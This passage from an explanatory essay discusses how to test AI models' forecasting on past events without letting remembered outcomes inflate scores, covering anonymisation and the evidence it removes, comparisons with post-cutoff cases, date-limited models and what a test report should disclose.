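All three scores were informative, but the one from the original text was the best. When the researchers combined it with an anonymised score in the same calculation, the anonymised score added no detectable information.

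The model probably did not predict the downgrades from memory, because they came after its training data ended. The true cutoff may be a little later than the stated one, but a few extra weeks would cover little of a twelve-month forecast. Wu and colleagues also examined calls from the year before the cutoff. The model could have read about some of the downgrades that followed those calls, but its scores were no better at predicting them, even when the forecast covered only three months.

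The two anonymised versions lost about the same amount, although neutering hid the companies far better. A disguise can therefore remove as much evidence as a stronger one and still leave the case recognisable. The recognition rate doesn't show whether the evidence has survived.

The size of the loss depends on the task. In one test, GPT-4o mini judged how positive each call was, and the researchers compared its answers with the movement of the share price around the call. Anonymising weakened that link by only about 6%, compared with 20 to 23% for downgrades. The loss was also small with news headlines. The first version of the study found a larger loss for smaller, more unusual companies and for calls full of uncertain language. If that holds elsewhere, testers who choose obscure cases to avoid memory will lose more by disguising them. The researchers suggest that a model has less information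 about such companies and so relies more on the names in the text. This is a little odd, since a company's name should add little if the model has little information about the company.

All of this evidence comes from company calls disguised with placeholders. Surrogates might do less damage, and nobody can tell from these figures how much a file on a ceasefire or a vaccine would lose if disguised.

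### Figures, names and places

To find out which details contained the signal, Wu and colleagues restored one kind at a time and left placeholders for the rest. Restoring figures and dates raised the 4.7 points to 5.8, as did restoring the names of people and organisations. Restoring place names gave only 4.9, and restoring a mixed group that included products, events and laws gave 5.1.

Restoring only the figures or only the names recovered about four fifths of the loss in each case, so the two must carry some of the same information. A model can probably judge the scale of a business from either its name or its revenue. This suggests that a tester who hides the names should try hard to keep the figures, at least as ranges or ratios. Place names may matter much more in a political case than on an investor call, because moving a border dispute to an unnamed region removes information about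 the mountains, the neighbours and the allies.

### Evidence lost and evidence read differently

S&P publishes ten factors that it considers when rating a company, such as cash flow, competitive position and the risks of the countries where the company operates. The researchers next had GPT-4o mini give a risk score for each factor, first from the original transcript and then from the anonymised ones. The model supported each score with an exact quotation, or left both blank if it found no evidence.

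The number of supported scores fell by about 4%, from 18,985 to roughly 18,300, but many of the quotations changed. On competitive position, the model found evidence almost as often as before, yet only 34% of its original reasons kept the same passage after the program inserted placeholders, and 30% after neutering. The number of reasons about country risk fell by 46% with placeholders and 40% with neutering. Some of these changes may be due to chance, which a tester using this method can measure by running the original twice.

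Wu and colleagues call this change of passages "evidence displacement". The second channel is "interpretive distortion", in which the model quotes the same passage but draws a different conclusion. Most scores became more pessimistic with placeholders in the text, and the average risk score for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity rose by about three to four percentage points.

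To divide the loss between the two channels, they calculated how well four sets of scores predicted downgrades. The measure was *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that a calculation explains, adjusted for the number of factors in it. One set used the original evidence and the original reading, and another used the anonymised version of both. The two mixed sets changed only the evidence or only the reading. The effect of each change depends on which comes first, so the researchers averaged over both orders:

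loss from displaced evidence = ½[(*R*²_original − *R*²_new evidence) + (*R*²_new reading − *R*²_both)]

In an invented example, the original scores explain 10% of the variation, the set with new evidence 9.4%, the set with a new reading 9%, and the set with both 8%. Adding new evidence lowers the figure by 0.6 points without the new reading and by 1.0 with it. Displacement accounts for the average of these, 0.8 of the two points lost, or 40%, and distortion for the other 1.2.

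In the real data, displacement accounted for about 41% of the loss and distortion for about 59%, with almost the same split for both kinds of anonymising. The split is an arithmetic breakdown that assumes the model's quotations are its real reasons, which they may not be. Still, it suggests that checking whether every piece of evidence is still in the file isn't enough. If the file keeps Boisjoly's objection word for word but no longer shows that the engineers had studied these joints for months, a reader may mistake the objection for nervousness.

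### The anonymisation gap

Downgrades take a year to show up, and many testers will want to know sooner how much a disguise has cost. For this, Wu and colleagues propose the anonymisation gap, which compares the model's two forecasts for a document and needs no outcome. Let *R* be the score from the original text and *A* the score from the anonymised text, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between them, then

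gap = |*A*/ρ − *R*|

In the downgrade data, ρ was about 0.9. A call with *R* = 1 and *A* = 0.9 has a gap of zero, because the anonymised score equals the value predicted by the usual relationship. A call with *R* = 1 and *A* = 0 has a gap of 1.

The gap measures disagreement. Reading it as lost information requires two assumptions:

- The anonymised text contains nothing useful about the outcome that the original lacks, so any departure from the original score is noise.
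- That noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, and does not depend on how high the original score was.

If both hold, and β is the strength of the link between the original score and the outcome, the link for anonymised documents with a gap of *g* is

β / [ρ(1 + *g*²)]

A gap of 1 therefore halves the anonymised score's predictive value compared with a gap of zero. The measured effect is at least in the same direction, as a gap one standard deviation wider than average weakened the link by about 37% for the version with placeholders and 24% for the neutered one.

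In a foresight test on old cases, the first assumption is the most likely to fail. If the model remembers the event, part of *R* is memory, and a wide gap may mean that the disguise worked. The gap is easier to interpret on post-cutoff cases disguised in the same way, which is half of a fuller comparison between old and new cases. The rescaling also hides a uniform shift. If a disguise makes every forecast ten percentage points more pessimistic, neither *A* nor the gap changes, but the Brier scores do, so a tester should also compare the plain averages.

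### When the name gets in the way

The first assumption also fails if a name misleads the model, because the anonymised text can then give a better forecast than the original. Glasserman and Lin (2023) reported such a case in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They asked GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price. They then simulated a trader who bought after good news, bet against the share after bad news, and held each position for about a day.

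The researchers expected the real names to help on headlines from 2015 to September 2021, which fell within the model's training period. But when they replaced each company and its products with "Blahblahblah", the average daily return on S&P 500 companies rose from 0.107% to 0.138%. In a broader collection that included many smaller companies, it rose from 0.251% to 0.310%, although that difference could more easily be due to chance.

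Glasserman and Lin call this the distraction effect, meaning that general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's reading of the text. One headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan, another drug company, for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad news for Allergan, but good news when Allergan's name was replaced with "Blahblahblah". Allergan's shares rose 6% the next day, then fell 15% six months later when the deal collapsed. The model may have answered wrongly about the next day because it was drawing on the later failure. If so, knowledge of the outcome leaked into the test and lowered the model's score.

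The higher returns do not mean that the model was right more often. For the S&P 500 companies, hiding the names reduced correct answers from 17% to 13% of all answers and wrong answers from 16% to 13%, while neutral answers rose from 67% to 74%. About half of the definite answers were right with or without the names. In the broader collection, wrong answers rose from 17.6% to 39%. Returns seem to have improved partly because hiding the names kept GPT-3.5 out of some very bad trades that it had entered with too much confidence when it saw the name. A foresight test that scores probabilities would also reward this caution, so a better score would not necessarily mean better foresight.

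After the training period, hiding the names seemed to help with the large companies and hurt in the broader collection, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These results conflict with the downgrade study less than they appear to. Glasserman and Lin hid only the company and its products, and kept the figures. They also tried spaCy, which Wu and colleagues used to insert placeholders, but dropped it because it often removed important content. A headline about one day's news also needs less background than a forecast of a company's finances over the next year. For a long case file, the downgrade study is probably the better guide, though a famous name could still distract.

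### Why agreement is a weak test

Mullins reports that, for articles models could no longer identify after neutering, the models drew the same sentiment from the original and neutered versions more than 90% of the time, and the two versions predicted share returns about equally well. The inventors of neutering treat any remaining advantage of the original text as an upper bound on how much the model gains from knowing the future. The bound holds if neutering also destroys information, because the advantage then includes that loss as well as the gain. But if the names distract the model, removing them helps the neutered version, which offsets some of the gain from memory. In Glasserman and Lin's data, the original text did worse, so the same reasoning would put the upper bound below zero.

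High agreement between the original and disguised versions can also hide an important difference. For the S&P 500 headlines, GPT-3.5's answers with and without the names agreed about 87% of the time, mostly because it called nearly two thirds of the headlines neutral in both versions. The trader's return still differed by more than a quarter. In the downgrade study, the original and anonymised scores correlated at 0.91, yet anonymising removed at least a fifth of their predictive value. In a test of 30 cases, the forecasts could agree on 27 and differ on the only three in which the evidence pointed away from the obvious answer.

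*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Manela, who helped to invent neutering, warns that masking "can destroy information" and may not remove all the benefit of hindsight. The team instead trained a series of models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, each on text that was available by its date. Such a model could be used to check whether a disguise has changed the decision. For a decision made in 2005, a model with a 2004 cutoff cannot have been trained on the outcome, so any consistent difference between its forecasts from the original and disguised files must come from the disguise. However, the largest of these models has 1.5 billion parameters, and may be too weak to follow a long argument about seals or exchange rates.

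### Eleven sets of questions without the names

Outside finance, the broadest evidence comes from Deußer and colleagues, who published their study in September 2026. They gave five models, all fairly old by then, questions from eleven standard tests, with the real names and with numbered placeholders. The effects varied widely:

| Test | Change in score across the five models, in points out of 100 |
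|---|---|
| Combining retrieved documents (RGB) | −22 to −48 |
| University-level and professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −3 to −10 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | −3 to −7 |
| Emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench) | 0 to −2 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −1 to +8 |

Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and the much weaker Teuken-7B only 2.3, from which the researchers conclude that stronger models depend more on names. But Qwen started from a higher score, and as a share of their original scores the two models lost about 10% and 8%. More than half of Qwen's loss also came from the RGB test alone.

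On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better without the names. The researchers suggest that names trigger false associations, which would be another form of distraction. But replacing words can also raise a score by spoiling the question. In one of their examples, a medical question, the software replaced three of the four possible answers with placeholders. The model chose the only answer it could still read and received full marks, although the printed key gives a different one.

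Another of their examples could have come from a file on a devaluation. In the original question, the euro cost $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and GPT-4o mini correctly answered that it had risen. After the software replaced both prices with placeholders, the question could not be answered, but the model stated that the euro had fallen. A tester who reads only the forecasts would see a mistake about exchange rates and not suspect that the file was at fault. It is worth asking the model which missing facts would change its forecast, although a model that answers as confidently as this one did may not notice that anything is missing.

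### Comparing the versions by hand

The cheapest check is a list of the causal links and background facts that the decision turned on, written before the disguise. It should include the reasons for confidence as well as the reasons for fear, or the disguised file will drift towards the real ending. The tester then looks for each item in the finished text. For a poor disguise of the Challenger file, the result might be:

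| Item in the original | In the disguised file | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cold stiffens the seals | "Flexible seals that stiffen in the cold" | Kept |
| The launch would be far colder than any before | "Below 60°F", for this launch and the coldest earlier one | Lost |
| A second seal might hold if the first was slow | Not mentioned | Lost, so disaster looks likelier |
| Damaged seals had never caused the loss of a shuttle | "Repeated seal failures" | Changed, so disaster looks likelier |
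| The customer objected to the advice | "The Federal Flight Bureau, Denning's main customer, was appalled" | Kept |

The list should also have room for additions. Details that are harmless one by one can make an odd combination. Greve and Sablica describe a swap that would move a company's day for financial analysts from New York in May to Texas in late March. Such events usually take place in May or June near the investment banks, so the new version is slightly strange. To reduce such oddities, their method gives priority to swapping names between passages with similar meanings. In a case file, a strange combination can mislead a model, which may treat an accident of the disguise as a clue.

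The tester should not be the only judge. A tester who knows that the seal failed will check every sentence about seals and skim the ones about ice. Reviewers who do not know the outcome should also check the case, with some reading the original and others the disguised version. Each reviewer writes down who can decide, what the options are, how strong the evidence is on each side, and who would be harmed. If the lists from the two versions differ more than lists from the same version do, the disguise has changed the decision. At least one reviewer per version should know the subject, since a layperson may not notice that a change of material has changed how a seal behaves.

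It is hard to compare the disguised and original versions of a famous case fairly, because anyone who reads the original will know how it ended. The tester can instead show reviewers short matching passages from both versions, in random order and without names, and ask whether the passages support the same conclusion to the same degree. This protects against hindsight fairly well, but reviewers who see only short passages will miss damage to the argument as a whole.

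### Forecasts from people and from several disguises

A more direct check is to have people make the forecast. The tester randomly assigns each person to read the original or the disguised version, excludes anyone who recognises the event, and compares the two groups' average probabilities. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the tester needs about 100 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points. With 15 people per version, the uncertainty in the difference is about 18 points either way, so finding no clear difference would be little evidence that the versions are equivalent. This method suits obscure cases best, because excluding everyone who recognises a famous case would leave hardly anyone in the group that reads the original.

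Models are cheaper, and the quotation method from the downgrade study carries over easily. For the Challenger file, the factors could be the temperature, the backup seal, the flight record, the laboratory tests and the pressure from the customer. A model reads the original and the disguised version, rates how far each factor points to disaster in each, and quotes a passage to support each rating. If it finds nothing to quote for a factor in the disguised version, evidence has disappeared. If it quotes the same passage but gives a different rating, context has disappeared. The ratings from the original may include hindsight, so when the ratings differ, the tester can only settle whether the disguise is at fault by rereading the passage.

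The tester can also compare several disguises that differ only in names, dates and wording, just as with invented settings, by collecting perhaps ten forecasts from each. Suppose the average forecast chance of a seal failure is 41% with the first disguise, 44% with the second and 70% with the third, while repeated forecasts from any one version stay within about five points of its average. The third disguise probably leaves out a reason for confidence or adds a hint of disaster.

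One further test can expose a fault that all the versions share. The tester changes a detail that should affect the forecast and checks whether the forecast changes. For example, if the tester moves the disguised launch to a mild morning, with a temperature at which earlier flights had little trouble, the predicted chance of seal failure should fall. If it stays at 41%, either the disguise has removed the connection between cold and seal failure, or the model never used it. Giving the same altered file to a few engineers would help show which, because they should lower their estimates if the connection is still in the text.

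## Deciding how far to disguise a case

Each extra layer of disguise makes an event harder to recognise, and most layers also remove something a forecaster could have used. Testers can measure this trade-off by running the same cases at several levels of disguise and recording three figures for each level:

- The recognition rate is the share of cases in which the model names the real event.
- The outcome-knowledge rate is the share in which the model, after reading the file, can say what really happened. Placebo questions help to show how many of these answers it made up.
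- The skill lost is the fall in the forecasting score compared with the file that keeps the real names. Testers should measure it on post-cutoff cases, where memory cannot help.

The results might look like this. All the figures are invented, and the score is the percentage of yes-or-no questions the model gets right.

| Version of the file | Recognises the event | Knows the outcome | Skill lost, in points |
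|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 95% | 80% | 0 |
| Names and dates replaced | 60% | 50% | 2 |
| Details generalised and text reworded as well | 15% | 10% | 6 |
| Fictional analogue | 5% | 3% | 15 |

Generalising and rewording a case lowers skill by four points more than replacing the names and dates does, but it cuts recognition by 45 percentage points, so it is probably worth doing. The fictional analogue lowers skill by another nine points and cuts recognition by only ten, so most testers would stop before it.

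How much evidence a tester should give up to hide the event better depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who only wants to rank models can accept a larger loss of evidence, provided that it affects all the models about equally. It may not, since Deußer and colleagues found that more capable models lost more points when names were removed. Sometimes one disguise hides the event better than another and also keeps more of the evidence, so the choice is easy. Often, though, the tester has to trade one for the other, as with the interviews that Li, Wen and Li disguised.

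For some cases, no level of disguise works well. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models the designs of 675 late-stage cancer trials, without the title, registry number or number of patients. The models returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69% of the trials. A trial's design includes the type of patient it accepts, the treatments it compares and the results it measures. A forecaster needs these same details to judge whether the trial will be completed, so blurring them enough to hide the trial would probably leave little to forecast from.

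### Separating memory from lost evidence

Suppose a model scores 80 on a set of old cases with the real names and 66 on the same cases in disguise. It may have scored higher with the names because it remembered the outcomes, or because the names told it something that people at the time also knew. The tester can separate the two by disguising some post-cutoff cases in the same way. These figures are also invented:

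| | Real names | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| Post-cutoff cases | 70 | 64 | 6 |

Let *s* be the score the model would get on the old cases with all the evidence and no memory of the outcomes. Let *m* be the points that memory adds, and *i* the points that the disguise costs in lost information. Then, on the old cases:

score with real names = *s* + *m*

score in disguise = *s* − *i*

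drop = *m* + *i*

On post-cutoff cases there is no memory to lose, so the drop is just *i*. Subtracting one drop from the other leaves the effect of memory:

*m* = (80 − 66) − (70 − 64) = 14 − 6 = 8

Adding the six points of lost information back to the disguised score gives *s* = 72, the best estimate of the model's real skill on the old cases. That is two points above its score on the post-cutoff cases, so the old cases were slightly easier. A tester who only compared 80 with 70 would have attributed all ten points to memory.

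The calculation assumes that the disguise removes as much useful information from the old cases as from the post-cutoff ones. If losing information actually lowers the score on the old cases by ten points, memory accounts for only four points. The study of credit downgrades, *Anonymization and Information Loss*, similarly assumes stability across the cutoff.

The two sets of cases also have to be comparable. They should cover similar subjects, with files of similar length and consequences over similar periods, but they need not be equally difficult, because a constant difference in difficulty cancels out. Comparability is easy to get wrong, as Fezzi's trials show. Fezzi measured skill as the chance that a model gives a higher probability of completion to a trial that finished than to one that stopped early, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the 675 old trials and 0.647 on 136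 later trials, which the registry did not list as finished or stopped until after the model's cutoff. Memory probably explains some of the difference. But all the old trials had published results, which was not required of the later ones, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

One way to check for such differences is to run a forecaster that has no memory on both sets. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which tests whether AI can find astronomy questions that later research went on to answer, includes a version that uses no language model. If a simple rule of this kind does equally well on old and post-cutoff cases, they are probably similar in difficulty. This check fails if the file leaks the outcome. For a cancer trial that stopped early, the registry's enrolment figure is the number of patients who had joined by then. The median was 96, compared with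 296 for completed trials. A simple statistical model that used this figure looked skilful, and its score changed between periods because the leak changed too. If such a figure stays in every version of the file, it can raise all four scores in the comparison without affecting the estimate of memory.

Finally, the calculation assumes that no memory survives the disguise. If some does, it raises the disguised score on the old cases and shrinks the drop, so 8 points underestimates the benefit of memory. A rough correction is possible from the table of disguise levels, where the model recalled the outcome of 80% of cases with the real names and 10% in disguise, so perhaps an eighth of the benefit remained. The 8 points would then be seven eighths of the total benefit, which would be about 9.1 points, and memory would account for about 1.1 points of the disguised score of 66. This correction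 misses any memory that affects a forecast but doesn't show up when the tester asks about the outcome.

### When the calculation gives a negative number

Glasserman and Lin published figures for all four cells in their study of GPT-3.5 and share prices, although they did not do this subtraction. The scores are average daily returns in hundredths of a percentage point:

| Headlines | Period | Real names | Masked | Drop |
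|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies | In training | 10.7 | 13.8 | −3.1 |
| | After training | 6.1 | 12.2 | −6.2 |
| Broader collection | In training | 25.1 | 31.0 | −5.9 |
| | After training | 16.3 | 11.1 | 5.2 |

For the S&P 500 companies, the estimated effect of memory is −3.1 − (−6.2) = 3.1, which could easily be due to chance. For the broader collection, it is −5.9 − 5.2 = −11.1. Combining the uncertainties of the two drops gives a 95% interval from about −22 to just below zero.

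The effect could be negative if later knowledge misled the model, as it may have done with Pfizer's bid for Allergan. Markets in 2022 also differed from those of 2015 to 2021, so the cases may not have been as comparable as the calculation assumes. The calculation measures the net effect of a model's knowledge of later events, so a result near zero does not prove that the model has no such knowledge.

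The uncertainty is also large in small tests. In the invented example, suppose the tester asks 200 questions about each set of cases, and the model's results with and without the names have a correlation of 0.5. The 95% interval around the eight points would run from about −1 to 17. The tester would need about 500 questions per set for an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point effect, and more if many of the questions concern the same few cases.

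A similar problem affected Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*. They used models that read central-bank documents to help estimate American economic growth from 2012 to 2024. With models that could have known the outcomes, the error was between 3.4% smaller and 0.9% larger than with models that could not. But with 50 quarters of data, the smallest differences the test could reliably detect were between 8.8% and 13.1%. They recommend publishing that limit. They also recommend publishing the result with each year left out in turn, because the sign of the effect depended on whether they included 2020 or 2021.

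Comparing two models with different training cutoffs is another way to check for memory. Claude Opus 5.5's training data run to June 2026, about six months later than GPT-5.5's. If Claude's advantage came from memory, it should have been largest on the 93 cancer trials whose final status appeared between the two cutoffs. Fezzi found that Claude led by 0.01 on those trials and by 0.24 on the 43 whose status appeared after both cutoffs. The larger figure is imprecise because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early, but these results do not suggest that memory produced the lead.

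### Models that cannot know the outcome

Date-limited models, which have learned only from text written before a decision, come closest to the ideal forecaster for comparison. They cannot remember the outcome, so the drop in their scores when old cases are disguised estimates how much useful information the disguise removes from those cases. The tester then doesn't have to assume that post-cutoff cases lose the same amount. The estimate may be too low for a stronger model, because a weaker model's score does not fall when the disguise removes a detail it could not use.

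Date-limited models can also show how well a forecaster does without memory. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the American economy had grown by more than 2% in a named quarter between 2000 and 2024. On the scale that Fezzi used, a model whose training stopped in 2011 scored 0.64, and about 0.6 on the later quarters alone. It seems to have learned associations with dates and periods that happened to help. Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. The weakest of them barely beat the 2011 model, though comparing it only with chance would suggest that it remembered the outcomes.

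Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each on similar amounts of text, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. When the models predicted share returns, those whose training covered the outcome period had an advantage of 0.264 percentage points per standard deviation. Comparing these models comes closer to isolating the effect of the cutoff than comparing models of different sizes, but all twelve are small.

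Larger date-limited models exist for earlier periods. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. To teach it to follow instructions, the team used example answers built from old books, because a modern model's answers would have brought in modern ideas. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930. A tester could give talkie the case for and against Britain leaving the gold standard in September 1931, a real devaluation that should be absent from its training data.

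Both models contain some later knowledge. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in theirs, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had dated by their first year of publication. Later volumes of those journals therefore got into the training data. Some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany also leaked into Talkie, so it would be a poor choice for testing whether anyone could have foreseen the consequences of the Munich agreement of 1938.

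Luo and colleagues measured such leaks by asking about 1,744 historical events. They marked the answers both strictly, requiring the right year, and more generously:

| Model | Recalls events before its cutoff | Recalls events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Luo's model, 1913 | 6–20% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Talkie, 1930 | 35–53% | 0.0–0.9% |

A low figure in the right-hand column is less reassuring when the model remembers little of anything. The 1913 model recalled 0.6% of later events and 20% of permitted ones. If it recalls leaked events no better than permitted ones, this suggests that information about roughly 3% of the later events had leaked, though some of its correct answers about them may have been lucky guesses.

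The main weakness of these models is their limited ability. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Talkie was the best of seven models when scored on the probability it gave the authentic answer compared with false ones. But when models had to write their own answers to questions of knowledge and inference, the conversational version of talkie scored 22.6 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1. In a foresight test, it would therefore be better to give talkie a fixed set of outcomes and measure the probability it assigns to each than to ask it for a written forecast. GPT-6 Astra's higher score doesn't make it a substitute, because a model can write convincingly in the style of 1884 and still contain knowledge of later events.

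If talkie forecasts poorly and a modern model forecasts well, we can therefore conclude little about memory. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that every available model differs from a historical one in more than its cutoff. Levine and colleagues built a modern counterpart to talkie with the same design and amount of computing, but it learned from web pages, while talkie learned from scanned print full of errors. In their experiments, training on conventionally scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. They estimate that enough old text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, which is far behind the models that most testers want to assess.

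The available models also cover only some periods and languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and another family with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Luo and colleagues mention small models with cutoffs up to 1963. None of these models has a cutoff in the 1980s. A model with a 1946 cutoff would have no information about how the Challenger launch ended, but it would also lack 40 years of engineering that everyone at Thiokol took for granted.

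### Disguise, waiting or an older model

Each method is weak in a different place:

| | Disguised old cases | Post-cutoff cases | Date-limited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | None | Until the outcome is known | None |
| Number of cases | Large, but each takes work | Small | Large, for decisions after the cutoff |
| Longest consequences | Decades or centuries | Usually months | Decades |
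| Models it can test | Any | Any, but the newest have the fewest cases | Only the date-limited models themselves |
| Main danger | Recognition and lost evidence | Too few cases to be sure of anything | Weak models and some leaks |

When consequences appear within a few months, post-cutoff cases are the best choice if there are enough of them, but even a busy field may have too few. Fezzi began with 2,603 cancer trials that had published results, yet a separate search for trials that ended after the cutoffs found only 136 for GPT-5.5 and 43 for all the models with a stated cutoff.

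Hardly any post-cutoff cases can test foresight about consequences that take decades. If a government signs a treaty in 2027, nobody can score a prediction of its effect on trade after 20 years until 2047. A tester could use old decisions whose long-term results have only just come in, but would have to disguise those as well. For example, a pension reform of 2006, judged by poverty among the old at the end of 2026, would be a post-cutoff case for any model trained before then. The model may still have read almost 20 years of interim figures that a minister in 2006 did not have.

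For long-term questions, disguised old cases are therefore the only way to test a strong model today. Post-cutoff cases can show how much the disguise lowers a model's score, but only on short-term forecasts. A name may matter more or less to a forecast for 20 years ahead than to one for six months, so the six-point drop in the example might not apply to long-term questions. Where a suitable date-limited model exists, running it on a sample of the old cases would help to check whether it does.

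### When to stop and what to drop

The tester should write the rules for stopping and for dropping cases before seeing any forecasts. Siddiqui and Perera set most of their thresholds in advance. One was that the correlation between their two rankings had to stay at or above 0.4 when they left out any one source of cases. Leaving out the two changes from an American bank lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.73. This met the threshold, but it shows how much can depend on two of the 33 cases.

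If a model names the event, the tester should look for the details that gave it away. The tester can remove those that played no part in the decision, then repeat the probes. The disguise has gone far enough when another round of changes doesn't lower the recognition rate, or when the next change would remove one of the causes or background facts that the tester listed before disguising the case.

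If most models can still identify the case and its outcome at that point, the tester should drop it. The Challenger file would probably have to be dropped, because the details that give it away, such as the cold, the seals and the 24 safe flights, are also the evidence needed to judge the decision. If only one model can identify the outcome, the tester need only drop that model's result for that case, as Siddiqui and Perera did, and also compare the models on the cases they all share.

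Sometimes the tester can report only a range for the model's skill. Without post-cutoff cases, the tester in the invented example would know only that the model scored 80 with the real names and 66 in disguise. If knowing the outcome never hurts, hiding the names never helps, and the disguise stops memory from helping at all, the model's real skill with the full evidence lies between 66 and 80. If the probes cannot rule out a recognition rate of up to 10%, memory could account for up to ten of the 66 points, and the range becomes 56 to 80. If two models' ranges overlap heavily, the tester should not use these cases to rank them.

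### What to disclose

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 papers on AI trading systems. For 16 of them, it mattered whether the model already knew the period it was trading in. Eleven gave no relevant information, five gave some, and none documented it fully. A report on a foresight test should include:

- the exact version of each model, its stated cutoff, its settings and the date of the test, with new probes for every new version
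- how the tester chose the cases, and when each outcome first became public, which can be earlier than the date in an official register
- the steps of the disguise, with at least one complete example
- the wording of the probes, and the recognition and outcome-knowledge rates for each model
- every case and every pair of model and case that the tester dropped, with the reason, and the scores with and without them
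- the scores in all four cells, with their uncertainty and the smallest effect of memory that the comparison could have detected
- for a date-limited model, a test for leaks in the whole system, including the instructions and any filters added later
- whether the model could search the web.

The last item can matter more than all the others. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* reports that, even with a date filter, searches returned at least one page that gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. On 93 questions with such a page, a model's Brier score was 0.24 when it read only pages free of later information and 0.11 when it read the most revealing ones.

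Testers who publish all their disguised cases with the answers may not be able to reuse them, because the cases may end up in the next model's training data. Fezzi released every prompt and reply, so anyone can check the results. Siddiqui and Perera published the results for each model but kept the real cases private, and Underwood and colleagues put only a sample of their questions online. Because disguised cases take days to write, it seems best to publish a few that the tester is ready to retire and let outside reviewers read the rest in confidence.
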